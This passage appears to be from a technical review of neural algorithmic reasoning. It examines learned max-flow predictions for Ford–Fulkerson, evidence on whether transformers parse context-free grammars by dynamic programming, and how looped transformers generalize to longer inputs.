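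The networks that learned flow and cut together still got 99% to 100% of the cut right on these graphs. For the best one, a linear formula applied to its internal vectors explained 98% of the variation in the size of the maximum flow from graph to graph. That network had apparently learned how much could flow, but not which edges the flow should use.

Georgiev and Liò also tested their networks on bipartite graphs, with almost perfect results, but they had trained the networks on such graphs, and their program accepted only valid paths. The contrast suggests that much of their success came from these two advantages, although the two studies measure different things.

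Numeroso and colleagues also applied their network to a task where Ford–Fulkerson can't be run because the capacities are unknown. The task is to classify the blood vessels in maps of mouse brains as capillaries, veins or arteries, given each vessel's length, its curvature and the distance between its ends. The researchers froze the trained network, added a new input layer, and trained only that layer so that the network reproduced Ford–Fulkerson's steps on a small artificial map. They then ran the network for a single step on three real maps, the largest with 5.8 million vessels, and gave the resulting vectors to ordinary classifiers as extra information.

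This raised the best classifier's accuracy, averaged over the three types of vessel, from 68.6% to 70.2% on one map, from 81.8% to 85.6% on another and from 59.3% to 68.1% on the largest. Vectors from Node2Vec, a general method based on random walks through the graph, came within two percentage points of these accuracies on every map. Node2Vec brought no improvement on the first map but achieved most of the gain on the other two, so most of the gain on those two doesn't seem to require knowledge of flow. A single step also isn't a maximum-flow computation, so these results are not evidence that the network can solve the problem on graphs of this size.

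*Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) extends the use of duality to NP-hard problems. It trains graph networks to imitate approximation algorithms that build solutions to a problem and its dual together. Each graph has a node for every variable of either problem, and each edge connects a variable of one problem to a variable of the other. For an NP-hard problem, the dual usually gives a bound on the best possible value rather than the exact value, but the bound can still show how far an approximate answer might be from the best one.

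### Letting an exact algorithm finish

When the capacities are known, an exact algorithm can solve the problem without a neural network. A prediction can still save time, because Ford–Fulkerson can start from any valid flow instead of from zero, and starting close to the maximum leaves less flow to add. *Predictive Flows for Faster Ford-Fulkerson* (Davies, Moseley and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use a predicted flow as a starting point even if it violates the constraints.

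Their algorithm first reduces the flow on any edge that is over its capacity. It then restores conservation by sending flow from nodes with a surplus to nodes with a shortage, along paths with residual capacity. It returns any remaining surplus to the source and makes up any remaining shortage by taking flow back from the sink. Finally, it runs Ford–Fulkerson until no augmenting paths remain.

In the four-node graph used earlier, the maximum flow sends one unit along s-a-t and one along s-b-t. Suppose the prediction is correct except that it puts 3 units on s→b, which has a capacity of 4. Node b then receives 3 units but sends on only 1. No node has a shortage, so the algorithm returns the 2 extra units from b to s. The final search finds no augmenting path, which confirms that the flow is now a maximum.

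Davies and colleagues define the error η of a prediction as its total difference from the nearest maximum flow, added up over all the edges. In this example η is 2. For a graph with m edges and whole-number capacities and flows, the running time is

O( min( m · η, T ) )

Here T is the worst-case running time of whichever version of Ford–Fulkerson the algorithm uses. Each search for a path takes time proportional to m. Each path removes at least one unit of surplus or shortage, or adds at least one unit to the total flow. The number of units to correct is at most a constant multiple of η.

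A poor prediction therefore makes the algorithm slower but can't make its answer wrong. Ford–Fulkerson always runs last, and it stops only when no augmenting path remains, which proves that the flow is a maximum. The repair requires solving at most three flow problems on graphs of about the same size, so even a useless prediction increases the worst-case time by no more than a constant factor, but on a particular graph, repairing a bad prediction can take longer than starting from zero. The output of Numeroso and colleagues' network could serve as a prediction for this algorithm, which would also fix the main weakness of their own repair, but they did not test this.

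Davies and colleagues tested the method on image segmentation, which separates an object from its background. Each pixel is a node, and the edge between two neighbouring pixels has a high capacity if they are similarly bright. The source and sink connect to pixels known to belong to the object or the background. The minimum cut then tends to follow the object's outline, where brightness changes sharply.

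The experiments used four sequences of ten images, each showing the same object while it or the camera moved. The maximum flow for each image served as the prediction for the next, so no neural network was needed. Starting from this prediction made Ford–Fulkerson 2 to 5 times faster than starting from zero, and the savings were larger for images with more pixels. Much of the gain came from the repair, which needed only short paths because consecutive images differed little.

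Davies and colleagues also prove that good predictions can be learned from examples if the graph stays the same and only the capacities change. They assume each set of capacities comes with one particular maximum flow. The best single prediction for a set of solved examples then gives each edge its median flow across the solutions. Choosing each edge's flow separately can violate conservation, but the algorithm repairs this anyway. The main limitation is that the prediction can't be transferred to a graph with different nodes or edges.

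A graph network could make predictions for new graphs because it uses the same learned weights on a graph of any shape. *Graph Neural Network-Informed Predictive Flows for Faster Ford-Fulkerson and PAC-Learnability* (Wiesler and Baxley, 2026) proposes using one either to predict the starting flow or to score edges by their likely usefulness. In the scoring version, the network runs once, and Ford–Fulkerson then builds its augmenting paths through the highest-scoring edges.

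Bad scores can't make the final answer wrong either, as long as the algorithm continues until no augmenting path remains. But they could make the algorithm very slow, because a path built around a high-scoring edge may be longer than the shortest augmenting path, which the Edmonds–Karp rule requires. In the textbook's four-node example, if the neural network kept giving the edge of capacity 1 the highest score, the number of rounds could grow with the capacities of the other edges.

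Wiesler and Baxley claim in their abstract that the method needs significantly fewer augmentations in practice, but in their introduction they call the improvement in running time a hypothesis. They give no measurements in their list of contributions, where they mention "experimental challenges" and code that supports "most data preprocessing steps". They also leave unfinished one of their proofs about the number of training examples, and expect the result to be negative. The measured speed-ups of 2 to 5 times come from experiments by Davies and colleagues, which reused earlier solutions without a trained network.

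## Do trained networks parse by dynamic programming?

Parsing should be easier to imitate than maximum flow in one respect, because the CYK algorithm never has to undo a step. Transformers learn to generate long strings that obey complicated grammars, and their internal vectors contain much of the parse tree. But their parses get worse as grammars become more ambiguous, and they usually fail on strings that are longer or more deeply nested than those in training.

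### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers have tested networks on four tasks that involve a context-free grammar. The examples below use the earlier grammar for a run of a's followed by the same number of b's.

| Task | The network receives | It must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The start of a string, such as aab | A legal ending, here b |
| Recognition | A whole string, such as aabb or aabbb | Yes or no |
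| Tree-finding | A whole legal string | Its parse tree |
| Parsing with a supplied grammar | A list of rules and a string | The tree or chart under those rules |

Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another. A network that always writes ab generates only legal strings, but it has not learned nesting. The difficulty of recognition depends on the illegal strings in the test, since a random mixture of a's and b's is much easier to reject than aaabb. Tree-finding is hardest when the grammar is ambiguous. Researchers then usually give each rule a probability and ask for the most probable tree, so the network has to compare alternatives.

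For generation, recognition and tree-finding, the grammar is usually the same in every example, so the network can store it in its weights. When the grammar is part of the input, the network has to apply rules it may never have seen. Recognition is then P-complete, so it is unlikely that any shallow network can do it for all grammars.

### Generating long strings

Most of the evidence for dynamic programming comes from a study of generation. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on strings from synthetic grammars with seven levels. In the harder grammars, the top level has one start symbol and every other level has three symbols, which at the lowest level are the letters 1, 2 and 3. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so a string has at most 3⁶ = 729 letters. In the hardest grammar, half of the strings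 have between 191 and 302 letters.

These grammars are locally ambiguous. For example, one of them has the rules 8→1 2 and 9→1 2 1, where 8 and 9 are intermediate symbols. After reading 1 2 1, a parser can't tell whether it has a complete 9 or an 8 followed by the first letter of something else. Bracket matching doesn't have this problem, because a parser can pair two brackets as soon as it reaches the closing one.

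The transformers learned only to predict the next letter, from 4.9 billion letters of text, and never received a parse tree. Allen-Zhu and Li then had them write new strings from scratch or complete strings from their first 50 letters. The results obeyed the grammar most of the time and were too varied for the networks to have memorised a small set. Luck can't explain this, because Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the hardest grammar has over 10⁸⁰ strings, while there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ ways to arrange three letters in a string of length 300.

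### Reading the tree from the network's vectors

To find out how the transformers did this, Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe, a simple formula trained to read information from a network's vectors. For every letter of a string, the probe predicted the symbol above it at each level of the tree. The probe was linear, and its weights depended on the positions of the letters but not on the letters themselves, so it could do little parsing of its own. The table gives its accuracy on the hardest grammar, from level 6, just above the letters, to level 2, just below the start symbol.

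| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| Attention using relative positions | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Fixed attention | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in missing letters | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Untrained | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

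In the networks that generate text, the vectors at or next to the last letter of a piece of the string are enough to identify the symbol that generated that piece.

The other evidence comes from attention. Dynamic programming builds a long piece from two adjacent shorter ones:

piece from k to j ← piece from k to i, and piece from i to j

If each piece's symbol is stored at its end, the network has to read from position i while working at position j. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the attention from each position to each earlier one, then subtracted the average for positions the same distance apart. The remaining attention was strongest from the end of one piece to the end of the piece next to it. They conclude that transformers of this kind "largely mimic dynamic programming".

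### What the probes do not prove

The row for fixed attention weakens this conclusion. In that network, each attention head takes a plain average over a set number of preceding letters, whatever they are, so it can't single out the ends of pieces. Yet the probe recovers the tree from it as accurately as from the network with relative positions, so a network can produce these probe results without the reading pattern that Allen-Zhu and Li describe. Attention that depends on the content still seems to help with prediction, since the network with relative positions predicted the next letter more accurately.

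The probe also tests only for symbols in the tree that generated the string, while CYK keeps the competing entries as well. On 1 2 1, CYK would record both an 8 for the first two letters and a 9 for all three, and only later determine which one fits. Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries in the final tree the backbone of the computation, and argue that a dynamic program doesn't need to compute all the others. They also concede that there are exponentially many ways to write such a program, and that identifying the one a transformer uses is nearly impossible. The claim that it uses one is therefore hard to refute. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to choose the next letter.

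Another limit is that these grammars have no recursion. A symbol can never contain another copy of itself, so the trees always have the same depth and the language is finite. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can generate strings from grammars of this general type if its number of layers grows in proportion to the grammar's depth. In the construction, attention depends only on position, as in the network with fixed attention. The theorem requires all the rules for a symbol to have the same length, which isn't true of Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar, and it doesn't show what networks learn in training. But it shows how a network could handle a fixed number of levels, using one or more layers for each, without a procedure that extends to unlimited nesting.

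### Finding the most probable tree

Tree-finding gives a more direct test, because researchers can compare the network's answer with CYK's. In *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (CKY is another name for CYK), Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) trained a transformer to label every stretch of a sentence separately, as either a type of phrase or not a phrase. A simple procedure then assembles the labels into a tree. The number of stretches grows with the square of the sentence length, while the number of steps in CYK grows with the cube.

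The first experiments used treebanks, which are collections of real sentences with parse trees marked by linguists. The baseline was a strong parser that runs a form of CYK on scores from the same pretrained transformer. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong phrases and missing ones.

| Parser | English | Chinese | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer labels only | 95.64 | 90.54 | 90.13 | 89.05 |
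| Transformer scores, then CYK | 95.48 | 92.13 | 90.32 | 88.55 |

The transformer alone did about as well and was roughly twice as fast. This doesn't show that it had learned CYK. Parsers of this kind use no explicit grammar, and the correct tree is the one the linguists chose. A network can often predict that tree from familiar word patterns, without comparing it with other possible trees.

Khalighinejad and colleagues therefore generated random grammars with 20 intermediate symbols and a probability for each rule, and used CYK to find the most probable tree for each sentence. They trained a new transformer for each grammar on about 200,000 sentences of at most 30 words. They arrived at this amount by adding data until accuracy stopped improving. The entropy in the table measures how uncertain the tree is, given the sentence. An entropy of 0.35 means there is rarely much choice between trees,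 while 9.74 is like choosing among at least several hundred equally likely trees.

| Rules | Entropy | Plain transformer, F1 | Same layer repeated, F1 | Repeated layer and gradient, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 98.31 | 98.61 | 99.06 |
| 400 | 3.99 | 87.86 | 89.89 | 91.07 |
| 800 | 9.74 | 74.80 | 79.91 | 81.78 |

CYK would score 100 in every row. The transformers' trees were less probable than CYK's, and the gap widened with ambiguity, so their errors were not just choices between equally good trees. The test sentences had the same range of lengths as the training sentences, so this failure is in distribution.

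The method in the last column relies on the fact that, in CYK, the best tree is the gradient of the best total score. Slightly raising the score of a chart entry in that tree raises the total, while a small change to any other entry has no effect. Khalighinejad and colleagues had the transformer compute a single score for the sentence, then predicted the tree from that score's gradient. This change and the repeated layer both make the network more like the algorithm. Both helped, as algorithmic alignment predicts, but neither came close to closing the gap on the most ambiguous grammar.

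Grammars with more rules are also harder because there is more to learn, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from ambiguity. Ambiguity could plausibly explain why these results differ from Allen-Zhu and Li's. Their strings are ambiguous locally, but the probe could recover most of the original tree from the whole string, which would be impossible if many trees fitted equally well. In the 800-rule grammar, many trees remain possible even at the end of the sentence, and the network has to compare their probabilities. Allen-Zhu and Li also used over a thousand times as much training text.

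### Longer and more deeply nested strings

Neither study tested strings beyond the training range. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) did, using 20,910 models trained on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. A regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory, while a context-free language may need a stack, a list in which only the top item is accessible. To check nested brackets, for example, a program can put each opening bracket on the stack and remove it when the matching closing bracket arrives.

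Transformers and simple recurrent networks failed to generalise on non-regular tasks. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, did generalise on those that need only a counter. Only networks with a built-in memory, such as a stack or a tape, succeeded on context-free tasks. Some of the other models fitted their training data perfectly but never generalised usefully, however much data and training time they had.

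The success of the networks with stacks is good evidence that built-in memory helps, but not that they learned dynamic programming. If the next symbol and the top of the stack determine each step, a program can parse from left to right without keeping a chart. CYK becomes useful when several steps look possible and the parser has to keep track of all of them.

A more recent result appears to contradict the finding about transformers. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained networks to recognise arithmetic expressions made from id, +, × and brackets, using strings of at most 12 symbols. The largest of four transformers, with 166,000 parameters, scored 100% on strings of 1,000 symbols, while the three smaller ones fell to nearly chance by length 50.

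Wei's main network was a cellular automaton with only 18,658 parameters, and it also scored 100% at length 1,000. Its cells form a square grid, with one cell for every pair of positions in the string, like a CYK chart. In each round, every cell uses the same learned rule to update its state from the cells around it and the two symbols at its pair of positions. Only the corner cell, which represents the whole string, is checked during training.

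The long test strings were much easier than their length suggests, because the legal ones had no nesting. Such an expression is a series of ids joined by operators, so a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise it. Both networks failed once brackets were nested two deep. The transformer that scored 100% on strings of 1,000 symbols scored 0% on the five-symbol string ((id)).

Changing the training data helped with nesting. When about 30% of the examples had brackets nested two to four deep, the automaton handled purely nested strings up to depth 10 and the transformer up to depth 7. But both networks got worse on long strings, with the transformer's accuracy falling to about 75% at length 1,000. So the training data largely determined which kind of longer string each network could handle.

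Wei also compares the automaton's grid with a CYK chart and finds a correlation of 0.71 between the grid's values and the chart entries for "this stretch is an expression". This is weaker evidence of dynamic programming than it seems, because much of the correlation could arise without combining shorter stretches into longer ones. Most of the training expressions had no nesting, and in an expression without brackets, a stretch is an expression exactly when it begins and ends with id. Each cell receives those two symbols directly. On the three other context-free languages Wei tried, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.25.

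### How a transformer could recognise any context-free language

These failures would be unavoidable if transformers lacked the capacity to parse. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, prove that they have it if they can repeat a block of layers and have enough blank padding symbols to use as working space. For a string of N letters, the sufficient resources are:

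| Grammar | Padding symbols | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | proportional to N⁶ | proportional to log N |
| Unambiguous | proportional to N³ | proportional to (log N)² |
| Unambiguous, with at most one intermediate symbol produced by each rule | proportional to N² | proportional to log N |

A parse tree can be very lopsided, which makes it difficult to parse with few repetitions. In the earlier grammar, S generates aaaabbbb by producing an a and a T, then the T produces a shorter S and a b, and so on. Each split removes one letter, so following the tree from the top takes about N steps.

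Jerad and colleagues instead split the tree near its middle. In this example, the aabb in the centre comes from an S of its own. The question of whether S generates the whole string then becomes two smaller questions:

- Does S generate the central aabb?
- Does S generate aaSbb, with a single S in place of the centre?

The network can answer both at once and split each again in the same way. A lemma from 1869 guarantees that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most about half the size. The recursion on a string of N letters therefore has at most 2⌈log₂(2N)⌉ levels plus a constant, which is 22 plus a constant when N is 1,000.

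The input doesn't include the tree, so the network has to try every possible split, which is why it needs so much padding. In a string of N letters, an ordinary question has a start and an end position, so there are about N² of them. A question with a gap, like the one about aaSbb, also needs the start and end of the gap, which gives about N⁴. To split a question with a gap, the network has to try every start and end of another inner piece, which multiplies the count by N² again, to N⁶. That is 64 million for a string of 20 letters and a trillion for 100 letters.

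### Why ambiguity costs more

For unambiguous grammars, the construction works upwards from the letters, as CYK does, but it can add many layers of the parse tree in one round. It keeps a set of established facts, such as "S generates letters 4 to 5". When a longer fact would follow from two shorter ones and one of those is already established, the network links the longer fact to the other. A fact becomes established if a chain of these links leads from it to an established fact.

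When the grammar is unambiguous, at most one chain connects any two facts. The links leading out of a fact then form a tree, which the network can check in about log N repetitions. About log N rounds of these checks are enough, for a total of about (log N)² repetitions. Each link joins two stretches that share an end, so three positions identify it, and the padding grows as N³.

An ambiguous grammar can derive the same fact in several ways, so chains can split and rejoin. Checking them becomes a general reachability problem on a graph of about N² facts. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for reachability, described earlier, needs padding proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, which here would again grow as N⁶.

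Jerad and colleagues prove that these amounts are enough, but not that they are necessary, so a method that needs less may exist for ambiguous grammars. They also assume that some attention heads can read from every position. If each position can read only from earlier ones, as in most language models, the padding rises to N⁷ for general grammars and N⁴ for unambiguous ones. The theorems cover only recognition with one fixed grammar, whose rules are already in the weights.

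### Small gains in training

Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers to recognise six sets of strings. The table shows the best accuracy from five runs.

| Language | Fixed depth | Repeated layers | Repeated layers and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a's and b's | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| Brackets of one type | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Brackets of two types | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Palindromes | 68% | 67% | 72% |
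| True Boolean formulas, ordinary notation | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| True Boolean formulas, postfix notation | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The largest gain, eight points of accuracy, came from repeating layers when evaluating formulas in postfix notation, where an operator follows the values it combines, as in "1 0 or". Padding added nothing. The theory predicts a gain most clearly for this task. Evaluating such formulas at every length requires depth that grows with the input unless TC0 = NC1, and Jerad and colleagues prove that about log N repetitions are enough, without padding.

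Even with enough depth to express a solution, the best network was wrong a quarter of the time. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, which may explain some of these errors, but it is more likely that training did not find the solution. The results on runs of a's and b's support this, because a transformer of fixed depth can recognise them by counting, yet the best one scored only 90%.

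The experiment is weaker evidence about the constructions that need more padding, because its padding grew only in proportion to N, whereas the theorem that covers palindromes uses N². Gains of one to four points in the best of five runs could also be partly due to chance.

### Building CYK into the network

Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing*, go further and build the algorithm into the network itself. Their network stores the whole chart in one large matrix P and the grammar in another, R. An entry such as "A generates letters i to j" is a product of three matrices, one each for i, A and j. A rule A→BC contains approximate inverses of the matrices for B and C, which cancel them and leave A. One multiplication applies every rule to every pair of adjacent pieces:

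P ← P + P · R · P

Repeating this fills in longer and longer pieces. The cancellation isn't exact, so noise accumulates, and another part of the network cleans up the entries after each step.

Zanzotto and colleagues tested the network on a grammar with three letters, four intermediate symbols and five rules for combining them. They scored it by F-measure, from 0 to 1, over all the entries in the chart. The short strings have 5 to 8 letters.

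| Model | Short strings | All test strings |
|---|---|---|
| CYK network, starting from the correct grammar | 0.806 | 0.775 |
| CYK network, starting from random weights | 0.412 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.007 | 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.067 | 0.305 |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 0.724 | |
| Gemma-27B, prompted | 0.299 | |

The paper presents this as a success for its network over language models, but the network's advantage depends on starting with the correct grammar in its weights. When it started with random weights and had to learn the rules from 3,000 examples, it did worse on the full test than Qwen3-8B, which had the same number of examples. Even with the correct grammar, it was much less accurate than the ordinary CYK program, which makes no errors. The architecture supplied the loops and the method of combination, but training still did not find the grammar's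 five rules.

The two prompted models had a different task, since they received the grammar and two worked examples in the prompt and had no special training. gpt-oss-20B got 94% of the entries it wrote correct, but left out about 41% of those it should have included. It partly succeeded at parsing with a supplied grammar, though only for one tiny grammar and very short strings.

### Which tasks networks have learned

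Transformers have done best at generating strings. They have learned to do this for grammars that are hard to parse locally, but those grammars have a fixed number of levels, and the transformers were tested on the same kind of strings they were trained on. Transformers have also learned to find parse trees for sentences from natural treebanks and from random grammars with little ambiguity, but not from highly ambiguous grammars, even when the sentences had at most 30 words.

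For recognition, the answer depends on what the language requires. Networks with stacks have learned some context-free tasks well enough to handle strings longer than those in training. Wei's transformer did so only for expressions that can be checked with a fixed amount of memory. When its data included nested brackets, it handled nesting only slightly deeper than in training. None of the networks trained in these studies learned to parse with a grammar supplied in the input.

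The evidence for dynamic programming is therefore strongest where a parser needs it least. Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers store the chart entries that end up in the final tree. A full chart also keeps the alternatives until the parser can compare them. A network that kept only the most likely entries would lose accuracy as ambiguity increased, as Khalighinejad and colleagues' transformers did.

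## Does repeating layers at test time cure the failures?

Jerad and colleagues' proof that transformers can recognise any context-free language uses a looped transformer, which repeats a block of layers more times for longer strings. If too few layers were the only cause of the failures, a looped transformer with enough repetitions should stay correct on inputs of any size. Trained looped transformers handle longer inputs than ordinary ones, often up to about twice the training length, but most still fail beyond that. The main exceptions have a step that is almost exact, or that rounds its results to clean values.

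### Training a block that can repeat

Several recent studies build on the method of Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*. Their network has one block of layers, B. If h stands for the current vectors and e for the vectors of the input symbols, each repetition, or loop, computes

h ← B( h + e )

Adding e in every loop keeps the original input available. For each training example, the network runs a set number of loops, such as one per input symbol, and training compares only the final output with the correct answer. Since the number of loops varies with input length, the same weights have to work for many loop counts, which encourages the block to learn a step it can repeat. The method needs no hints, but it requires knowing how many steps the task takes at each length.

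At test time, the network can follow the same rule for the number of loops. It can also run up to a limit and keep the output it is most confident in. Fan and colleagues found that this works well on tasks such as addition, where the network had learned to leave a finished answer unchanged. Other researchers vary the training. For example, one version in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) picks a random number of loops close to the input length. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model, Ouro, in which a trained gate chooses the number of loops for each token.

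Fan and colleagues' network, trained on strings of up to about 20 digits, could tell almost perfectly whether a 40-digit string contained an even number of 1s. It was also almost perfect at binary addition and copying with ten more digits than in training. Ordinary transformers with 20 times as many layers as its repeated block failed at that length.

### From short paths to long ones

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly what a simplified looped transformer learns when it is trained to identify which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. They trained it with K loops, froze its weights and then ran it for more than K loops.

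The input is a matrix P. Row i shows where one unit of some quantity, placed on node i, ends up after each node passes a share of what it holds to its neighbours. Repeating this spreads the unit evenly over all the nodes connected to i, and none of it reaches the others. An exact loop would cube the matrix, so t loops would carry out 3^t rounds of spreading. The trained network instead computes

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · ( P^(3^t) − E )

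Every entry of E is 1/N, where N is the number of nodes, so E spreads one unit evenly over all nodes regardless of the graph's edges. The network is exact if γ is 1, but if γ is below 1, each loop moves the result towards E, in which all nodes look connected.

Yang and colleagues prove that, from a suitable starting point and with every renaming of the training graphs, training leads to

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

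Here δ is the average squared error that K exact loops would leave on the training graphs, and κ is the average number of connected components minus one. The spreading is usually not quite complete after K loops, so a γ just below 1 can slightly reduce the training error. The effect of this γ is tiny over K loops but grows quickly when more loops are run. For a network trained with five loops on 13-node paths, the formulas imply that the graph-dependent part keeps 99.9% of its strength after five loops, about 17% after twelve and 0.5% after thirteen.

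The network therefore works only within a window. With too few loops, information doesn't get from one end of a path to the other, and with too many, the network reports connections that don't exist. Let H be roughly the number of loops an exact network would need for the hardest training graph. The main theorem says that, under a condition on the training graphs, a single number of test loops T solves every graph of the same total size that an exact network could solve in fewer than T loops. As H grows, the gain T − K is proportional to

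H · 3^(K − H)

Training with about H loops on paths of length s is enough to solve paths of length up to nearly s², as s becomes large. One more training loop raises this to nearly s⁴.

The table shows the longest paths the network solved in graphs of 8,192 nodes. The tests stopped at paths of 4,096 nodes.

| Nodes in each training path | Trained with 5 loops | Trained with about H loops |
|---|---|---|
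| 13 | 1,000 | 1,000 (5 loops) |
| 21 | 96 | 1,549 (6 loops) |
| 34 | 56 | 4,096 (7 loops) |
| 56 | 31 | 4,096 (8 loops) |
| 93 | 32 | 4,096 (9 loops) |

A network with only five loops, trained on 93-node paths, couldn't solve even paths of that length. As in the earlier work on connectivity, the network learned to ignore the edges because it was trained on graphs beyond its capacity.

These figures are best cases because Yang and colleagues calculated the ideal result of training with very high precision and used the test answers to choose the number of loops. In ordinary training, starting from a γ of about 0.96, a network trained with eight loops failed to improve even with the larger of two computing budgets. With four loops, the graph-dependent part initially has a weight of 0.96^40, or about 0.2. With eight loops, the weight is 0.96^3280, which is practically zero, so the gradient provides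 almost no signal for training.

### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, compared looped and fixed-depth transformers. In their task, five people each hold a ball of a different colour, and the input gives the starting arrangement followed by a list of swaps between pairs of people. The network must name the ball each person holds at the end. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps, and the looped transformer ran one loop per swap.

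The researchers compared the smallest looped network, which had a single layer, with a seven-layer transformer that used about the same computation in training. Both scored 100% on new examples with 2 to 10 swaps. The table gives the share of longer examples in which each network got all five balls right.

| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Fixed, seven layers | 28.1% | 0% |
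| Looped, four wider layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Fixed, twelve wider layers | 38.1% | 0% |

Looping clearly helped, but even the best looped networks were close to guessing on 40 to 80 swaps. Extra loops gave only a limited improvement. For a two-layer looped network, 25% more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the number of loops raised it only to 24.4%.

Too few layers can't fully explain the fixed-depth networks' failure either. According to the formula fitted to Merrill and Sabharwal's similar reshuffling task, 12 layers can handle about 55 steps if the training data include sequences that long. Jung and colleagues' 12-layer transformer scored 0% on sequences well short of that, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in network width and amount of training.

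The input format also made a large difference, even with the same number of loops. Adding a standard encoding of each token's position reduced the one-layer looped network's score on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. Also describing each swap with several tokens instead of one reduced the score to 0.3%. Both versions still scored 100% on the training lengths, but the steps they had learned worked only at familiar positions.

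The results also do not fit a constant error rate. If the one-layer network were equally likely to make an error at every swap, 90.6% accuracy at an average of 15 swaps would imply about 77% at 40. It scored 4.6% on 20 to 40 swaps, so its steps must become much less reliable on longer inputs.

### Information that is present but unusable

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked for the cause inside two kinds of looped transformer. Each input gives a starting item and a list of relations, where each relation maps each item to exactly one item. The networks must apply the relations in order, and they trained on lists of up to 11 relations.

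The first network, which follows Fan and colleagues' method, stores the current item at a fixed position at the end of the input. In each loop, it applies the next relation to that item. When the researchers replaced the stored vector with one from another example, the network applied its own next relation to the new item. This worked in 95.2% of cases at the 14th relation, which is beyond the training range.

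The vector for each relation also indicates whether the network has already used that relation. Overwriting the 14th relation's vectors with versions from after its use reduced accuracy at that step to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between "unused" and "used" vectors restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as with no overwriting. On long inputs, the strength of this signal stayed near 28 up to the 15th relation, then fell to 16.1 by the 21st and 9.1 by the 23rd.

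The stored item also deteriorates. On inputs of length 30, the network applied the 12th to 19th relations correctly only 5.5% of the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced the stored vector with the one from the same loop of a run on just the first 20 symbols, accuracy rose to 83.6%. Both runs had completed the same number of loops and had the same relation to apply next, so a lack of loops can't explain the difference.

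The second network receives the input only once, trains with a random number of loops between 2 and 8, and passes the current item along from one relation's position to the next. After a few extra loops, the researchers could still read an early item correctly from its vector in 96.9% of cases, but the network's score for the result of the next relation fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a correction for the vector's "age" raised the score to 0.698. A probe could therefore recover the right item even when the network's next step could no longer use it.

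Neither network reliably corrected its mistakes, so errors accumulated over the steps. Errors also became more frequent in later steps because the vectors that each step depends on deteriorated.

A network can answer correctly on a longer input without following every step. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies a number by a given factor, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed divisor. If the divisor is 4, two consecutive steps with a factor of 2 turn any starting value s into 4s + 3, which always leaves a remainder of 3, so the network can ignore everything before those steps. Both networks generalised to longer inputs more often when the divisor was composite, which allows such shortcuts, than when it was prime.

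A loop does not have to correspond to one step of the task either. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained one network to follow eight edges of a graph in eight loops and another to do it in six. Intermediate outputs showed that the networks could reach the same answer through different sequences of predictions.

### Rounding the state between steps

Each loop has to leave its result in a form that the next loop can use. Suppose a network starts at 0 and should add 1 in each loop but adds 1.04. After 13 loops it has 13.52, which rounds to 14 instead of 13. If it rounds to the nearest whole number after every loop, the error never builds up. But if a single loop is off by 0.6, rounding turns this into an error of 1, which later loops keep. Rounding only removes errors smaller than 0.5, so larger ones must be rare or the network must learn to correct them.

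Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. Each input is a graph in which some nodes start with a number. Every other node's value comes from adding, subtracting or multiplying the values of earlier nodes and taking the remainder after division by 23. The looped transformer computes one level of the graph per loop. They trained it on graphs of up to 32 nodes and counted an answer as correct only if every node's value was right.

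When the network passed its vectors on unchanged, accuracy slowly declined on graphs larger than those in training. Converting each vector to the nearest combination of fixed symbols after every loop improved the results significantly. Corrupting some of these symbols during training then taught the network to correct wrong values in the next loop, and it became nearly perfect on graphs of up to 128 nodes. All three versions were trained on the correct values at each loop, so this extra supervision doesn't explain the differences between them, but it does require knowing the algorithm's intermediate results.

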